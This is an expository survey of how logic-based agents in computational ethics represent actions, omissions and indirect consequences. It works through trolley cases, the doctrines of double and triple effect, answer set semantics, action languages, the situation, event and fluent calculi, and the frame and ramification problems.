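# Modelling omissions and indirect consequences of actions in logic-based agents

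## The problem and the cases used to test it

A logic-based agent is a computer program that stores a description of its surroundings in a formal language and decides what to do by deriving conclusions from it. The approach owes much to John McCarthy, an early AI researcher. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2003) describes his plan to use ideas from philosophical logic to formalize commonsense reasoning. Sarmiento and Bourgne (2022) use the word "agent" for a technical object that takes in information from its environment and acts to modify it, and they warn against confusing this with agency as philosophers of action discuss it.

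Some researchers use such programs to work out whether conduct is morally permissible. One attraction is that a formal language leaves little room for vagueness. In *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015) argue that turning an ethical theory into a program exposes its hidden steps and inconsistencies. But the programmer must write down much that people normally take for granted.

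*Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2018) uses the example of a bystander who lets a child drown in a pond to argue that people are responsible for what they fail to do. To judge the bystander, a program needs a model of change, so that it can derive what happens to the child with and without a rescue. It also needs a way to represent not acting, because a plain record of events would leave out the bystander's inaction. Finally, it needs to link conduct to outcome, because people in other towns also failed to rescue the child, but only the bystander's failure has the right connection to the death. Sarmiento and Bourgne's framework separates these tasks: an action model works out what happens, a causal model traces what led to what, and an ethical model assesses the result.

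### The bystander case

Most researchers in this area test their programs on the trolley problem. Otsuka (2008), in *Double effect, triple effect and the trolley problem*, credits the basic case to the philosopher Philippa Foot, with modifications by Judith Jarvis Thomson. In their version, five people are in danger. Dietz Saldanha, Hölldobler and colleagues (2018), in *The Weak Completion Semantics and Equality*, reduce the five to two for simplicity, which changes nothing that matters to the logic.

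A trolley is heading for two people on the main track. Its conductor has fainted, and the banks are too steep for the two people to get off the track in time. Hank is standing next to a switch that can send the trolley onto a side track, where there is one man. The trolley will kill that man if Hank throws the switch and the two people if he doesn't.

A *fluent* is a property of the world that can change over time. Here the fluents describe where the trolley is, which way the switch points, whether a stretch of track is clear and where people are standing. Dietz Saldanha and colleagues number the approach to the switch 0, the main track beyond it 1 and the side track 2. They write t0 for a trolley on segment 0, c0 for a clear segment 0, m or s for a switch set to the main or the side track, h1 for a human on segment 1, and d for a dead human. A *state* describes which fluents hold at one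 moment. The opening state is t0, c0, m, h1, h1, h2, with a separate list for casualties that is still empty. The notation uses multisets, in which repetitions count, because an ordinary set would merge the two people on segment 1 into one.

States change in two ways. An *action* happens only if an agent chooses it and its preconditions hold; Hank can change the switch or do nothing. A *triggered event* happens by itself as soon as its conditions hold. With the trolley on segment 0, the track clear and the switch at m, the trolley rolls onto segment 1, and with the trolley and a human on the same segment, the trolley kills the human. Dietz Saldanha and colleagues speak of actions "by the trolley", while Berreby and colleagues prefer "automatic events", which makes it plainer that nobody is deciding anything. The whole case then unfolds like this:

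| Stage | Hank does nothing | Hank changes the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Trolley on 0, switch to main, nobody dead | Trolley on 0, switch to side, nobody dead |
| Trolley rolls on | Trolley on 1 | Trolley on 2 |
| First death | One of the two on the main track | The man on the side track |
| Second death | The other person on the main track | None: no further event can occur |

Doing nothing has its own column because the program treats it as an option to compare with the alternative. Pereira and Saptawijaya's *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic* does much the same in an earlier program. Hank either throws the switch or watches, and the paper describes watching as an omission.

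### The frame, qualification and ramification problems

A human reader fills in most of that table without noticing, but somebody has to give a program the missing knowledge. Three long-standing problems in logic-based AI concern how to supply it.

The *frame problem* is how to state what an action changes without also listing everything it leaves unchanged. If we state only that Hank's action sets the switch to the side track, it does not follow in classical logic that the two people are still on the main track afterwards, because moving the switch could have moved them too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, ruling out such effects by hand takes almost one formula for every pair of an action and a property. The usual remedy is to assume *inertia* by default, meaning that a property, or *fluent*, keeps its value unless something changes it.

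The *qualification problem* is that no list of preconditions for a real action or event is complete. The trolley follows the switch unless the switch is broken, and then, as Dietz Saldanha and colleagues remark, it may derail. Adding ice on the rails or a fallen tree to the list of exceptions would still leave it incomplete, so programmers write rules that hold in normal conditions and allow for exceptions.

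The *ramification problem* is how to derive the indirect consequences of an action. A robot that takes a cup from a cupboard also moves the spoon resting in the cup, though no description of taking cups mentions spoons. Similarly, Hank's action directly changes only the position of the switch. The man's death follows from that position, the trolley's motion and where the man is standing. This is the most pressing of the three problems for ethics, because what people mainly care about in Hank's choice is an indirect consequence of it.

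### The footbridge and the loop

A good model of change would let Hank predict how many people die on each option. The remaining cases test whether knowing this is enough for a moral verdict. Kamm (2024), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, defends the artificiality of such cases on the ground that philosophers construct them like scientific experiments, so that one principle implies an act is permissible and a rival principle implies it is not.

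In the footbridge case, Ian is on a bridge over the track beside a heavy man, and there is no switch. If Ian throws the man onto the track, the man's body stops the trolley and the two people further along survive. If Ian does nothing, the two people die.

In the loop case, Ned stands at a switch, as Hank does, but his side track loops back to the main track. A heavy man is on the loop. If the trolley hits him, it slows down and the two people on the main track have time to escape. If nobody were on the loop, changing the switch would not save them.

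In every case, one person dies if the agent acts and two die if he does not, so anyone who judges by numbers alone must treat Hank, Ian and Ned alike. The cases differ in the part that the one man plays. Hank's rescue would work just as well if the side track were empty, whereas Ian and Ned can save nobody unless the trolley hits someone. Ned's case is the awkward one for a programmer because his bodily movement is the same as Hank's. A program that checks only the type of action, or only the final list of the dead, cannot distinguish the two cases. It has to examine the causal route from the action to the deaths.

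People disagree about these cases more than the logic programming literature sometimes suggests. Pereira and Saptawijaya, summarizing studies by the legal scholar John Mikhail with five people on the main track, list the bystander's act as permissible and the footbridge and loop acts as impermissible, and report that demographically diverse populations widely share these judgments. The footbridge verdict is fairly secure, but respondents to Marc Hauser's online Moral Sense Test split roughly evenly on a case modelled on the loop. Thomson herself argued in 2008 that the bystander may not turn the trolley, though she had long accepted that he may. A program that outputs "permissible, impermissible, impermissible" therefore matches one body of survey results, but this does not show that its moral judgments are correct.

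### Double effect and triple effect

The *doctrine of double effect* is the principle that programmers have most often used to separate the bystander from the footbridge. Its origin, by the account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, lies in Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. Later writers turned it into a list of conditions for an act with both a good and a bad effect. In ordinary words:

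1. The act itself is morally good, or at least indifferent.
2. The good effect does not come about by means of the bad effect.
3. The agent intends only the good effect and merely foresees the bad one.
4. The good effect is large enough to justify accepting the bad one.

Hank meets all four conditions. The two are safe once the trolley leaves the main track, whatever happens to the man on the side track. In the footbridge case, Berreby and colleagues hold that pushing somebody satisfies the first condition because it concerns only the act itself, and a push, unlike a theft or a lie, is not wrong in itself. The numbers also satisfy the fourth condition. Ian fails the second and third because he uses the man's death to stop the trolley, and Ned fails for the same reason.

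The doctrine excuses a harm that the agent foresees but does not intend only if there is also a proportionate reason, and plausible versions require the agent to look for less harmful alternatives. It also has a well-known weakness, which philosophers call the problem of closeness. Strictly speaking, Ian needs a heavy body on the track and has no use for the man's death. If he may describe the death as a regrettable side effect of using the body, the doctrine no longer forbids anything in the footbridge case. To rule out that description, its defenders need a principled account of which harms are so close to an agent's means that the agent must count as intending them. According to the encyclopedia, the problem has no clear resolution so far.

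In the loop case, many philosophers think that Ned may change the switch, but the doctrine of double effect forbids it. Frances Kamm's *doctrine of triple effect* is meant to permit it by distinguishing acting *in order to* cause a harm from acting *because* the harm will occur. Pruss (2020), in *Reducing Triple Effect to Double Effect*, describes the structure as an act with a good effect that the agent intends and an evil effect that the agent foresees, where the evil leads to a further good. The agent does not intend this further good, but it is still one of the reasons for acting, for example because it removes an objection to the plan.

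On this account, Ned changes the switch in order to get the trolley away from the two people. An objection to doing so is that the loop would only bring the trolley back, but the collision with the man removes that objection. Ned therefore acts because the trolley will hit the man, and he need not be acting in order to make it hit him. The same reasoning does not apply to Ian, because his throw helps the two people only by putting a body in the trolley's way.

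Whether this works is disputed. Liao (2008), in *The Loop Case and Kamm’s Doctrine of Triple Effect*, argues that even if one accepts the distinction, it does not seem to apply to the loop case, and questions whether it has any moral significance. *Intentions, motives and the doctrine of double effect* (2010) defends a distinction of this kind between effects an agent intends and effects that motivate the action, on the view that permissibility depends partly on how an action forms the agent's character. Dietz Saldanha and colleagues use a coarser distinction between direct and indirect intentional killing, which is easier to program but not quite what Kamm proposed.

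### Reading a rule and an answer set

Programs for these cases consist of rules. Each rule has a *head* on the left of an arrow and a *body* on the right, and the head holds whenever everything in the body holds. Commas mean "and". A rule without a body is a fact; a rule without a head is a constraint, which excludes any situation where its body holds. In source code the arrow usually appears as `:-` or `<-`. A toy program for Hank's case needs three lines:

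```
loose.
runs_on_main ← loose, not switched.
two_die ← runs_on_main.
```

The trolley is loose. If it is loose and the switch has not moved, it runs on the main track. If it runs on the main track, the two people die. The word `not` stands for *default negation*, so `not switched` holds when the program gives no grounds for `switched`. This is weaker than asserting that the switch has not moved, which has a separate sign, `¬`. The three lines yield `two_die`, but adding the fact `switched` removes that conclusion. In classical logic, an extra premise never cancels a conclusion. Berreby and colleagues chose a logic in which it can because moral judgments can also change with new information, as when we learn of an extenuating circumstance for a theft.

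An *answer set* is a set of statements that a program supports in full, with nothing missing and nothing extra. Checking a candidate takes three steps:

1. Delete every rule with a `not` that the candidate contradicts.
2. Strike out the remaining `not` conditions.
3. Find the smallest set of statements that satisfies the rules still standing, and compare it with the candidate.

The candidate {`loose`, `runs_on_main`, `two_die`} does not contain `switched`, so the middle rule stays and shrinks to `runs_on_main ← loose`. The smallest set satisfying the resulting rules is the candidate itself, so it passes. The candidate {`loose`, `switched`} contradicts `not switched`, so the middle rule is removed. The smallest set satisfying the remaining rules is {`loose`}, which lacks `switched` because no rule supplies it, so this candidate fails.

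Other programs have several answer sets. Pereira and Saptawijaya write one rule that places a man near Ian if no rock is there, and another that places a rock there if no man is. One answer set then contains the man and another contains the rock. Berreby and colleagues use the same feature in their 2018 paper to generate every course of action open to an agent, with one answer set for each scenario.

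Dietz Saldanha and colleagues interpret rules differently. A statement can be true, false or unknown, and each program has a single least model, which makes statements true or false only where the rules require it. A statement that is not the head of any rule is unknown. The toy program would therefore not determine what happens to the two people until the programmer added an explicit assumption that `switched` is false. A later fact that `switched` is true would override that assumption.

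## Preconditions, direct effects and persistence

To predict what happens if Hank changes the switch, a program needs a description of when he can do so, what the action changes directly and what stays the same. Researchers have devised several notations for this, which differ most in how they handle what stays the same. *Diagnostic reasoning with A-Prolog* notes that people often reduce the frame problem to finding a concise and accurate statement of inertia.

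Three fluents from the bystander case are enough for a comparison. `t0` is true while the trolley is on the approach to the switch, `h2` is true while the man is on the side track, and `side` is true when the switch points to the side track. At the start, `t0` and `h2` are true and `side` is false. Suppose that Hank can change the switch only while the trolley is on the approach.

### The action languages A, B and C

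Gelfond and Lifschitz, in *Action Languages*, define several small notations for describing actions. Each description represents a *transition system*, a diagram with a node for every state and an arrow for every possible change, each arrow labelled with an action. An action is executable in a state if at least one arrow with its label leaves that state, and deterministic there if at most one does.

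Language A has a single sentence form, "action causes literal if condition", where a literal is a fluent or its negation. Hank's action needs one line:

```
change causes side
```

To find the new state, we first collect the effects whose conditions hold in the old state. Here that gives only `side`. The new state must contain all these effects, and anything else in it must come from the old state. If s is the old state, s′ the new one and E the set of effects, then:

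E ⊆ s′ ⊆ E ∪ s

The old state is {`t0`, `h2`, `¬side`}. The new state takes `side` from E, which rules out `¬side`. It must also give `t0` and `h2` values, which can only come from the old state because no effect mentions them. The result is {`t0`, `h2`, `side`}. Inertia comes from the right-hand half of the formula, so the programmer doesn't have to write it explicitly.

A has no sentence form for preconditions, but a pair of contradictory effects does the same job. We can add:

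```
change causes ¬side if ¬t0
```

Once the trolley has left the approach, the action would have to make `side` both true and false. No state can satisfy that, so no arrow for the action leaves the current state, and the action is not executable. Gelfond and Lifschitz use this method to translate STRIPS, an early planning language with explicit preconditions, into A. The version of language B in *Answer Set Planning* (2022) has a separate law for stating when an action is executable, which for Hank would be `executable(change, {t0})`.

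B extends A with static laws, which relate fluents within one state and are a source of ramifications. Its formula for the new state is:

s′ = Cn(E ∪ (s ∩ s′))

The overlap s ∩ s′ contains the facts that inertia preserves, and Cn adds the facts that follow by the static laws. Because s′ appears on both sides of the equation, a program has to propose a new state and check it, much as it checks a candidate answer set. For the candidate {`t0`, `h2`, `side`}, the overlap with the old state is {`t0`, `h2`}. Adding the effect `side` produces the candidate again, so it passes the check.

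In C, inertia is optional and the programmer declares it fluent by fluent:

```
change causes side
nonexecutable change if ¬t0
inertial side, ¬side, t0, ¬t0, h2, ¬h2
```

C distinguishes between a fact that holds and a fact that has a cause. A state counts as a result of an action only if the applicable laws determine the value of every fluent in it. The declaration `inertial h2` means that if the man was on the side track before and is there now, his being there has a cause. Without this declaration, no law would determine whether he is still there, so Hank's action would have no resulting state.

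The extra work is useful for fluents that do not persist by themselves. Gelfond and Lifschitz give the example of a paper cup with a hole in it, which is empty unless someone has just filled it. A moving trolley's position is similar, because built-in inertia would keep the trolley on the approach until some action or event moved it.

C also allows for uncertain outcomes. If the lever can stick, we can replace the first line with `change may cause side`. Two arrows labelled `change` then leave the opening state, one to a state where the switch has moved and one to a state where it has not.

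### The situation calculus

John McCarthy introduced the situation calculus in 1963, and Ray Reiter gave it the form most researchers now use. In Reiter's version, a situation is a history of actions. S0 is the situation before anyone has acted, and do(change, S0) is the situation after Hank has changed the switch. Each fluent takes a situation as an argument, so Side(S0) is false and Side(do(change, S0)) should be true.

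Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *Actions*, set out Reiter's solution to the frame problem, which uses one precondition axiom for each action and one *successor state axiom* for each fluent. If somebody can also move the switch back, Hank's case needs these two, among others:

```
Poss(change, s) ≡ T0(s)
Side(do(a, s)) ≡ a = change ∨ (Side(s) ∧ a ≠ changeback)
```

The first axiom makes changing the switch possible exactly when the trolley is on the approach. Under the second, the switch points to the side track after an action exactly when either the action was `change`, or the switch already pointed there and the action was not `changeback`.

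The general form for a fluent F is:

F(do(a, s)) ≡ P(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬N(a, s))

The derivation goes as follows:

1. Gather into P all the conditions under which an action makes F true, and into N all the conditions under which an action makes F false.
2. Assume that these lists are complete. If F has gone from false to true, P must have held, and if F has gone from true to false, N must have held.
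3. Assume that P and N never hold together and that different action names stand for different actions.

Together, these statements are equivalent to the single axiom. If neither P nor N holds, the axiom reduces to F(do(a, s)) ≡ F(s), which is inertia. The axiom therefore depends on the programmer having listed everything that can change the fluent. If we forgot `changeback`, the axiom would imply that the switch, once moved, stays on the side track for ever.

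Brachman and Levesque estimate that writing out what does not change takes about 2 × A × F axioms for A actions and F fluents, or about 1,000 axioms for 10 actions and 50 fluents. For the same domain, Reiter's method needs 60, plus the axioms that keep action names distinct.

The successor state axiom does not depend on an action's preconditions. The expression do(change, s) is well formed even when the trolley has already passed, and the axiom still implies that the switch has moved. Brachman and Levesque therefore separate *projection*, which works out what would be true after a sequence of actions, from *legality*, which checks that each action was possible when its turn came. A program that skipped the legality check could credit Hank with a rescue that was no longer possible.

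### The event calculus

Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced the event calculus in 1986. It attaches fluents to points in time instead of histories, and its main rules fit in two lines:

```
holds(F, T2) ← happens(E, T1), initiates(E, F, T1), T1 < T2, not clipped(T1, F, T2).
clipped(T1, F, T2) ← happens(E, T), terminates(E, F, T), T1 < T, T < T2.
```

A fluent holds at a time if an earlier event started it and no event has ended it in between. To apply these rules to Hank, we list what each event starts and ends, and then what happens when. Since the calculus tracks fluents that events start, it is convenient to give the switch's original position a fluent of its own, `main`:

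```
initiates(start, main, T).    initiates(start, t0, T).    initiates(start, h2, T).
initiates(change, side, T).   terminates(change, main, T).
happens(start, 0).            happens(change, 1).
```

If we leave the trolley's movement aside, the fluent `side` holds at time 3 because `change` started it at time 1 and nothing has ended it since. `h2` also holds, because nothing has ended it since time 0. `main` does not hold, because `change` ended it at time 1.

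Inertia comes from the default negation in `not clipped`. A fluent persists as long as the program cannot derive that something ended it. If we later learn that somebody moved the switch back at time 2, we add that event and a rule by which it ends `side`, and the program no longer derives that `side` holds at time 3.

We can add Hank's precondition in two ways. We could make it a condition for the effect, by writing `initiates(change, side, T) ← holds(t0, T)`. Hank can then still pull the lever too late, but this has no effect. Or we could write a constraint, `← happens(change, T), not holds(t0, T)`, which excludes any history in which he pulls it too late. The first is often better for a moral assessment, because a futile attempt is still something that Hank did.

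The calculus needs no action for waiting, because time passes whether or not anyone acts. Berreby and colleagues extend the calculus with rules for omissions.

### The fluent calculus

With Reiter's axioms, a program still has to carry every fact forward separately. To show that the man is on the side track after five actions, it applies the axiom for that fluent five times, and it does the same for every other fact it needs. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, distinguishes this inferential frame problem from the representational one, which concerns how much the programmer has to write down.

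His remedy is to treat the whole state as a single object. The symbol ∘ joins fluents into a state, and an equation describes what an action adds and removes. In the notation of Dietz Saldanha and colleagues, where m and s are the two positions of the switch, the equation for Hank's action is:

State(after) ∘ m = State(before) ∘ s

The old state is t0 ∘ c0 ∘ m ∘ h1 ∘ h1 ∘ h2. Substituting it on the right gives:

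State(after) ∘ m = t0 ∘ c0 ∘ m ∘ h1 ∘ h1 ∘ h2 ∘ s

We can now cancel m on both sides, which leaves t0 ∘ c0 ∘ h1 ∘ h1 ∘ h2 ∘ s. Everything Hank did not touch carries over in this one step. The method also works when we know only part of the state, since a variable can stand for the unknown remainder and pass through the equation unchanged.

The cancellation depends on treating states as multisets. If repetitions did not count, so that m ∘ m equalled m, a new state that still contained m would also satisfy the equation, and the equation would not guarantee that the switch had left its old position. Thielscher nevertheless forbids any state from containing the same fluent twice. Dietz Saldanha and colleagues drop this restriction because they use repetitions to count people.

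They also write their rules differently. Each rule lists what an event consumes and what it produces:

| Event | Consumes | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| Trolley rolls onto the main track | t0, c0, m | t1, c0, m |
| Trolley rolls onto the side track | t0, c0, s | t2, c0, s |
| Trolley kills a person on the main track | t1, h1 | t1, d |
| Trolley kills the man on the side track | t2, h2 | t2, d |

A precondition that still holds after the event has to appear in both columns. For example, the switch is still at m after the trolley rolls over it, so the first rule has to restore m.

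The program has no rule for Hank's action, although one could be written that consumes t0 and m and produces t0 and s. Instead, it contains as a fact the state that results from his choice, with the switch already at s. Dietz Saldanha and colleagues do this because the calculus's usual starting point would require their method to cover every possible state, whereas an agent like Hank has only a few options. The drawback is that the precondition and direct effect of the one action we want to judge are not in the program, because the programmer has worked them out by hand.

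### The Yale shooting problem

Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, showed that we can't obtain inertia just by writing down what actions change and telling the program to prefer histories with as few changes as possible. Their example is now known as the *Yale shooting problem*, after the university where they worked.

Someone loads a gun, waits a moment and then shoots at Fred, whom later authors turned into a turkey. Loading makes the gun loaded, and shooting a loaded gun at Fred kills him. In the simplest version, shooting does not empty the gun. We expect Fred to die, but two histories fit the description:

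| After | Expected history | Unwanted history |
|---|---|---|
| Loading | Gun loaded, Fred alive | Gun loaded, Fred alive |
| Waiting | Gun loaded, Fred alive | Gun unloaded, Fred alive |
| Shooting | Gun loaded, Fred dead | Gun unloaded, Fred alive |
| Number of changes | 2 | 2 |

In the unwanted history, the gun becomes unloaded without explanation during the wait. This adds one change but removes another, because Fred survives. Minimising change therefore does not favour the expected history, so the program cannot derive that Fred dies.

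The same thing could happen in a trolley case. Suppose the main track is empty, and Hank sends the trolley towards the man on the side track and waits for it to arrive. In one history, the trolley kills the man. In another, the switch slips back during the wait and nobody dies. The second history again has no more changes than the first, so a program that minimised change could not derive that Hank's action kills anyone.

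The difficulty comes from counting changes without regard to their causes, and all the notations above avoid it. By Reiter's axiom, a loaded gun stays loaded unless the action unloads it, and waiting does not. In the event calculus, no event during the wait ends the fluent, and in C, nothing would cause the gun to become unloaded. Hanks and McDermott found that the difficulty depended neither on the logic nor on the way of representing time, and judged the logics they had considered inherently incapable of this kind of default reasoning. The example does not rule out default reasoning as such, however, since the event calculus also depends on it.

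Thielscher works through the shooting in the fluent calculus, in a version where firing also empties the gun. Firing has two possible effects, death and an empty gun, and his procedure generates one axiom for each combination of effects that do or do not occur. One of the four combinations is contradictory. The other three cover an unloaded gun, where nothing changes; a loaded gun and a victim who is already dead, where only the gun changes; and a loaded gun and a living victim, where both change. The procedure is mechanical, but an action with n conditional effects may need up to 2ⁿ axioms.

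### Exceptions and the broken switch

All of this assumes that the equipment works. Reiter's precondition axiom is an "if and only if", so it implies that its list of preconditions is complete. If we learn that a broken switch cannot move, we have to rewrite the axiom as Poss(change, s) ≡ T0(s) ∧ ¬Broken(s), and rewrite it again for every further exception.

An *abnormality predicate* lets us add exceptions without touching the original rule. In the program of Dietz Saldanha and colleagues, an event such as the trolley's rolling downhill takes place only if its preconditions hold and nothing is abnormal about it, which they write as `¬ab(downhill)`. A further line makes the normal case the default:

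```
ab(downhill) ← ⊥
```

⊥ stands for falsehood and ⊤ for truth. Without this line, the abnormality would be unknown, like `switched` in the toy program, and so would the trolley's movement. Answer set programs don't need the line because they have default negation.

Now suppose that we find out that the switch is broken. We add two lines:

```
ab(downhill) ← broken
broken ← ⊤
```

To evaluate the program, we use "or" to join all the bodies that share a head, and read the arrow as "if and only if". Before the discovery, `ab(downhill)` was equivalent to ⊥, which is false. Afterwards it is equivalent to ⊥ ∨ `broken`, which is true. The new information overrides the default, even though the program still contains the old line.

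If we instead required the positive condition `normal(downhill)`, we would have to state `normal(downhill) ← ⊤`. When we learned of the broken switch, we might add `normal(downhill) ← ⊥`, but the two lines together make `normal(downhill)` equivalent to ⊤ ∨ ⊥, which is still true. An "or" is true if any part of it is true, so a fact overrides an assumption of falsehood, whichever is added first. We would have to find and delete the original line, which Dietz Saldanha and colleagues point out is more complex than adding a fact.

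However, an abnormality predicate only blocks a conclusion. With `ab(downhill)` true, the trolley stays on the approach and nobody dies, which is not what one would expect of a runaway trolley at a broken switch. Dietz Saldanha and colleagues leave out the possible derailment, which would need another rule for what happens instead. It also matters which rule includes the exception. If the fault only stops the lever from moving the switch, the abnormality belongs to Hank's action, and the trolley should continue along the main track and kill the two people.

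### What each language can express

The notations agree about Hank's action, so the choice between them depends on what else a case contains.

| Notation | Source of inertia | Simultaneous events | Uncertain outcomes | Explicit time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Built in | No | No | No |
| B | Built in | No | Possible with static laws | No |
| C | Declared for each fluent | Yes | Yes | No |
| Situation calculus, basic version | Successor state axioms | No | No | No |
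| Event calculus | No event has ended the fluent | Yes, with extensions for joint effects | With extensions | Yes |
| Fluent calculus, Thielscher's version | The equation leaves other fluents alone | No | Yes, by joining outcomes with "or" | No |

Many moral cases involve simultaneous events. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues, 2022) describes two factories that start production at the same time. The wastewater from either would be enough to deprive a village of drinking water. In a language that allows only one event at a time, one factory has to start first, which changes the case. The basic situation calculus is also limited to named actions, so it cannot represent hidden events outside the agent's control.

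Sarmiento and colleagues wanted a language with simultaneous and triggered events, deterministic actions and discrete time. A, B and the deterministic part of PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, do not allow simultaneous events. The next more expressive languages were C, which is adapted to nondeterministic actions, and PDDL+, which is adapted to actions with a duration. They therefore designed a language halfway between deterministic PDDL and PDDL+. They preferred the PDDL family because it is mature, has many users and makes it easy to exchange problems.

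The practical argument seems stronger to me than the objection to C. A programmer can write purely deterministic descriptions in C, as Gelfond and Lifschitz do for a suitcase with two latches, which somebody can flip one at a time or together.

### One step with the update rule

In the language of Sarmiento and colleagues, a state gives every fluent exactly one value, and all fluents are inertial. The *actual effects* of a set of events are those of their effects that were not already true. The rule for the new state is then:

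new state = (old state − literals that the actual effects contradict) ∪ actual effects

To see simultaneous events at work, we can start the trolley a little further back. Let `far` be true while it has not yet reached the approach, and let Hank act while `far` or `t0` holds. At the first moment, Hank changes the switch and the trolley rolls onto the approach:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Old state | `far`, `¬t0`, `h2`, `¬side` |
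| Effect of Hank's action | `side` |
| Effects of the trolley's movement | `¬far`, `t0` |
| Actual effects | `side`, `¬far`, `t0` |
| Literals to remove | `¬side`, `far`, `¬t0` |
| New state | `h2`, `side`, `¬far`, `t0` |

Only `h2` comes through from the old state, because no event affected it.

The extra stretch of track is necessary. If the trolley were already on the approach with the switch at main, its movement onto the main track would be triggered at the same moment as Hank's action. Priorities between events settle only conflicts between their effects, and these effects do not conflict, so the switch would move but the trolley would already be on its way to the two people. A programmer who overlooked this would conclude that Hank cannot save them.

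Restricting the rule to actual effects makes no difference to the new state, since adding a literal that is already there changes nothing, but it matters for the record of who did what. In an example from Sarmiento and colleagues, someone presses a light switch when the light is already on, so the action takes place without its expected effect. Likewise, if another bystander had already set the switch to the side track, Hank's pull on the lever would still count as an event, but the program would not list the switch's position among the pull's effects.

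## Deriving indirect consequences

With the notations above, a program can work out that Hank's action moves the switch. It needs further rules to derive the man's death, because the description of moving a switch doesn't include it. Early methods for writing such rules produced the consequences people expect, but also some that make no sense.

### State constraints and minimal change

A *state constraint* is a formula that is true in every possible state of the world. The simplest way to derive indirect consequences is to write down such constraints and have the program look for a new state that contains the action's direct effects, satisfies the constraints and otherwise differs as little as possible from the old state. *A Causal Theory of Ramifications and Qualifications* (McCain and Turner, 1995) discusses an exact version of this method that Winslett published in 1988. It rejects a state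 if another state also contains the direct effects and satisfies the constraints but changes only some of the fluents that the first one changes.

The method handles simple cases well. Suppose that a turkey is walking and a constraint requires anything that walks to be alive. If an action kills the turkey, the program derives that the turkey also stops walking, even though the description of the action doesn't include that effect.

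A suitcase that Fangzhen Lin described in 1995 causes more trouble. It has two latches and a spring, and it is open whenever both latches are up. At the start, latch 1 is up, latch 2 is down and the case is closed. Somebody then raises latch 2. Four states contain this direct effect:

| Latch 1 | Latch 2 | Case | Fluents that change | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Open | Latch 2, case | Accepted |
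| Down | Up | Closed | Latch 2, latch 1 | Accepted |
| Up | Up | Closed | Latch 2 | Rejected: violates the constraint |
| Down | Up | Open | All three | Rejected: more change than necessary |

The suitcase should spring open, but the program also accepts a state in which it stays shut because latch 1 has dropped by itself. Each outcome involves two changes, and neither set of changes contains the other, so the method gives no reason to prefer the open suitcase.

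A trolley program could fail in the same way. Suppose a constraint requires any man on the same stretch of track as the trolley to be dead. When the trolley arrives on the side track, the program can satisfy the constraint by making the man dead or by removing him from the track. Each option adds one change, so the program can't derive that Hank's action kills anyone.

McCain and Turner prove that Winslett's method is equivalent to one that doesn't compare changes, so the preference for small changes doesn't explain why the method allows the state with the dropped latch. In their reformulation, the new state must consist of exactly those literals that follow from the direct effects, the constraints and the facts that have persisted. The state with the dropped latch meets this condition. The case has stayed closed and latch 2 is up. Since the case would be open if both latches were up, latch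 1 must be down.

Somebody who found the suitcase closed with latch 2 up could validly draw this inference. In *Ramification and Causality*, Thielscher (1997) describes the information in such implications as evidential. An observer can use it to decide what to believe about latch 1, but it gives no reason to think that raising latch 2 would make latch 1 move. In *Causal Theories of Action and Change*, McCain and Turner (1997) say that a state constraint rules out certain states but contains no information about causes.

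One early remedy was to divide the fluents into two groups, only one of them subject to inertia. The latches would belong to that group and the state of the case would not, so the program would open the case rather than move a latch. This works for the suitcase, but Thielscher objects that no single classification works for some fluents. A switch in an electric circuit, for instance, normally stays where it is, but not if a relay in the same circuit can move it.

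Lin instead added causation to the language. In an online discussion, Sandewall quotes Lin's definition of a predicate `Caused(p, v, s)`, which is true if something unspecified causes the fluent p to have the truth value v in situation s. Other researchers also replaced constraints with directional rules, though they wrote and applied them differently.

### Static laws and causal theories

In language B, a directed rule takes the form of a *static law*. Gelfond and Lifschitz describe the suitcase with one such law and two sentences for each latch:

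```
open if up1 ∧ up2
toggle2 causes up2 if ¬up2
toggle2 causes ¬up2 if up2
```

The sentences for latch 1 are the same with the numbers changed. The static law excludes the state with both latches up and the case closed, which leaves seven of the eight combinations.

We find the new state using the formula for B from the previous section, s′ = Cn(E ∪ (s ∩ s′)). For each candidate, we take the facts it shares with the old state, add the direct effect `up2` and apply the static law. The candidate satisfies the formula if the result is the same as the candidate.

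| Candidate | Shared with the old state | After adding `up2` and applying the law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `up1`, `up2`, `open` | `up1` | `up1`, `up2`, `open` | Passes |
| `¬up1`, `up2`, `¬open` | `¬open` | `up2`, `¬open` | Fails: nothing supplies `¬up1` |
| `¬up1`, `up2`, `open` | Nothing | `up2` | Fails: nothing supplies `¬up1` or `open` |

The state with the dropped latch now fails because the program can apply the law only from its conditions to its conclusion. It can't derive that a latch is down from the fact that the case is closed.

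The direction also matters when somebody lowers latch 2 again. The case stays open because no law closes it when a latch is lowered. This is correct for a suitcase, but the programmer would need a further law for a lamp that goes out as soon as the circuit breaks.

McCain and Turner use the same kind of check with rules such as `¬alive ⇒ ¬walking`, which means that being dead causes a turkey not to walk. Suppose an action's direct effect is to make a dead turkey walk. Given a state constraint that only living things walk, the program would infer that the action also brings the turkey back to life. With the directed rule, no state passes the check, because walking requires the turkey to be alive and the action does not cause it to be. McCain and Turner conclude that nobody can perform an action that implies a change it doesn't cause. Their rules can therefore imply preconditions that the programmer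 didn't write.

A programmer can also state explicitly that a constraint should only block actions. In an example that McCain and Turner adapt from Lin and Reiter, an emperor permits at most one of two blocks to be yellow. Block 2 is yellow, and somebody wants to paint block 1 yellow too. If the decree works as an ordinary constraint, painting block 1 yellow changes the colour of block 2. If the programmer writes it as `yellow1 ∧ yellow2 ⇒ false`, nobody can paint block 1 yellow. A program that judges conduct needs to avoid both results, because the emperor's subjects can disobey him and the program cannot find them at fault for an act it treats as impossible.

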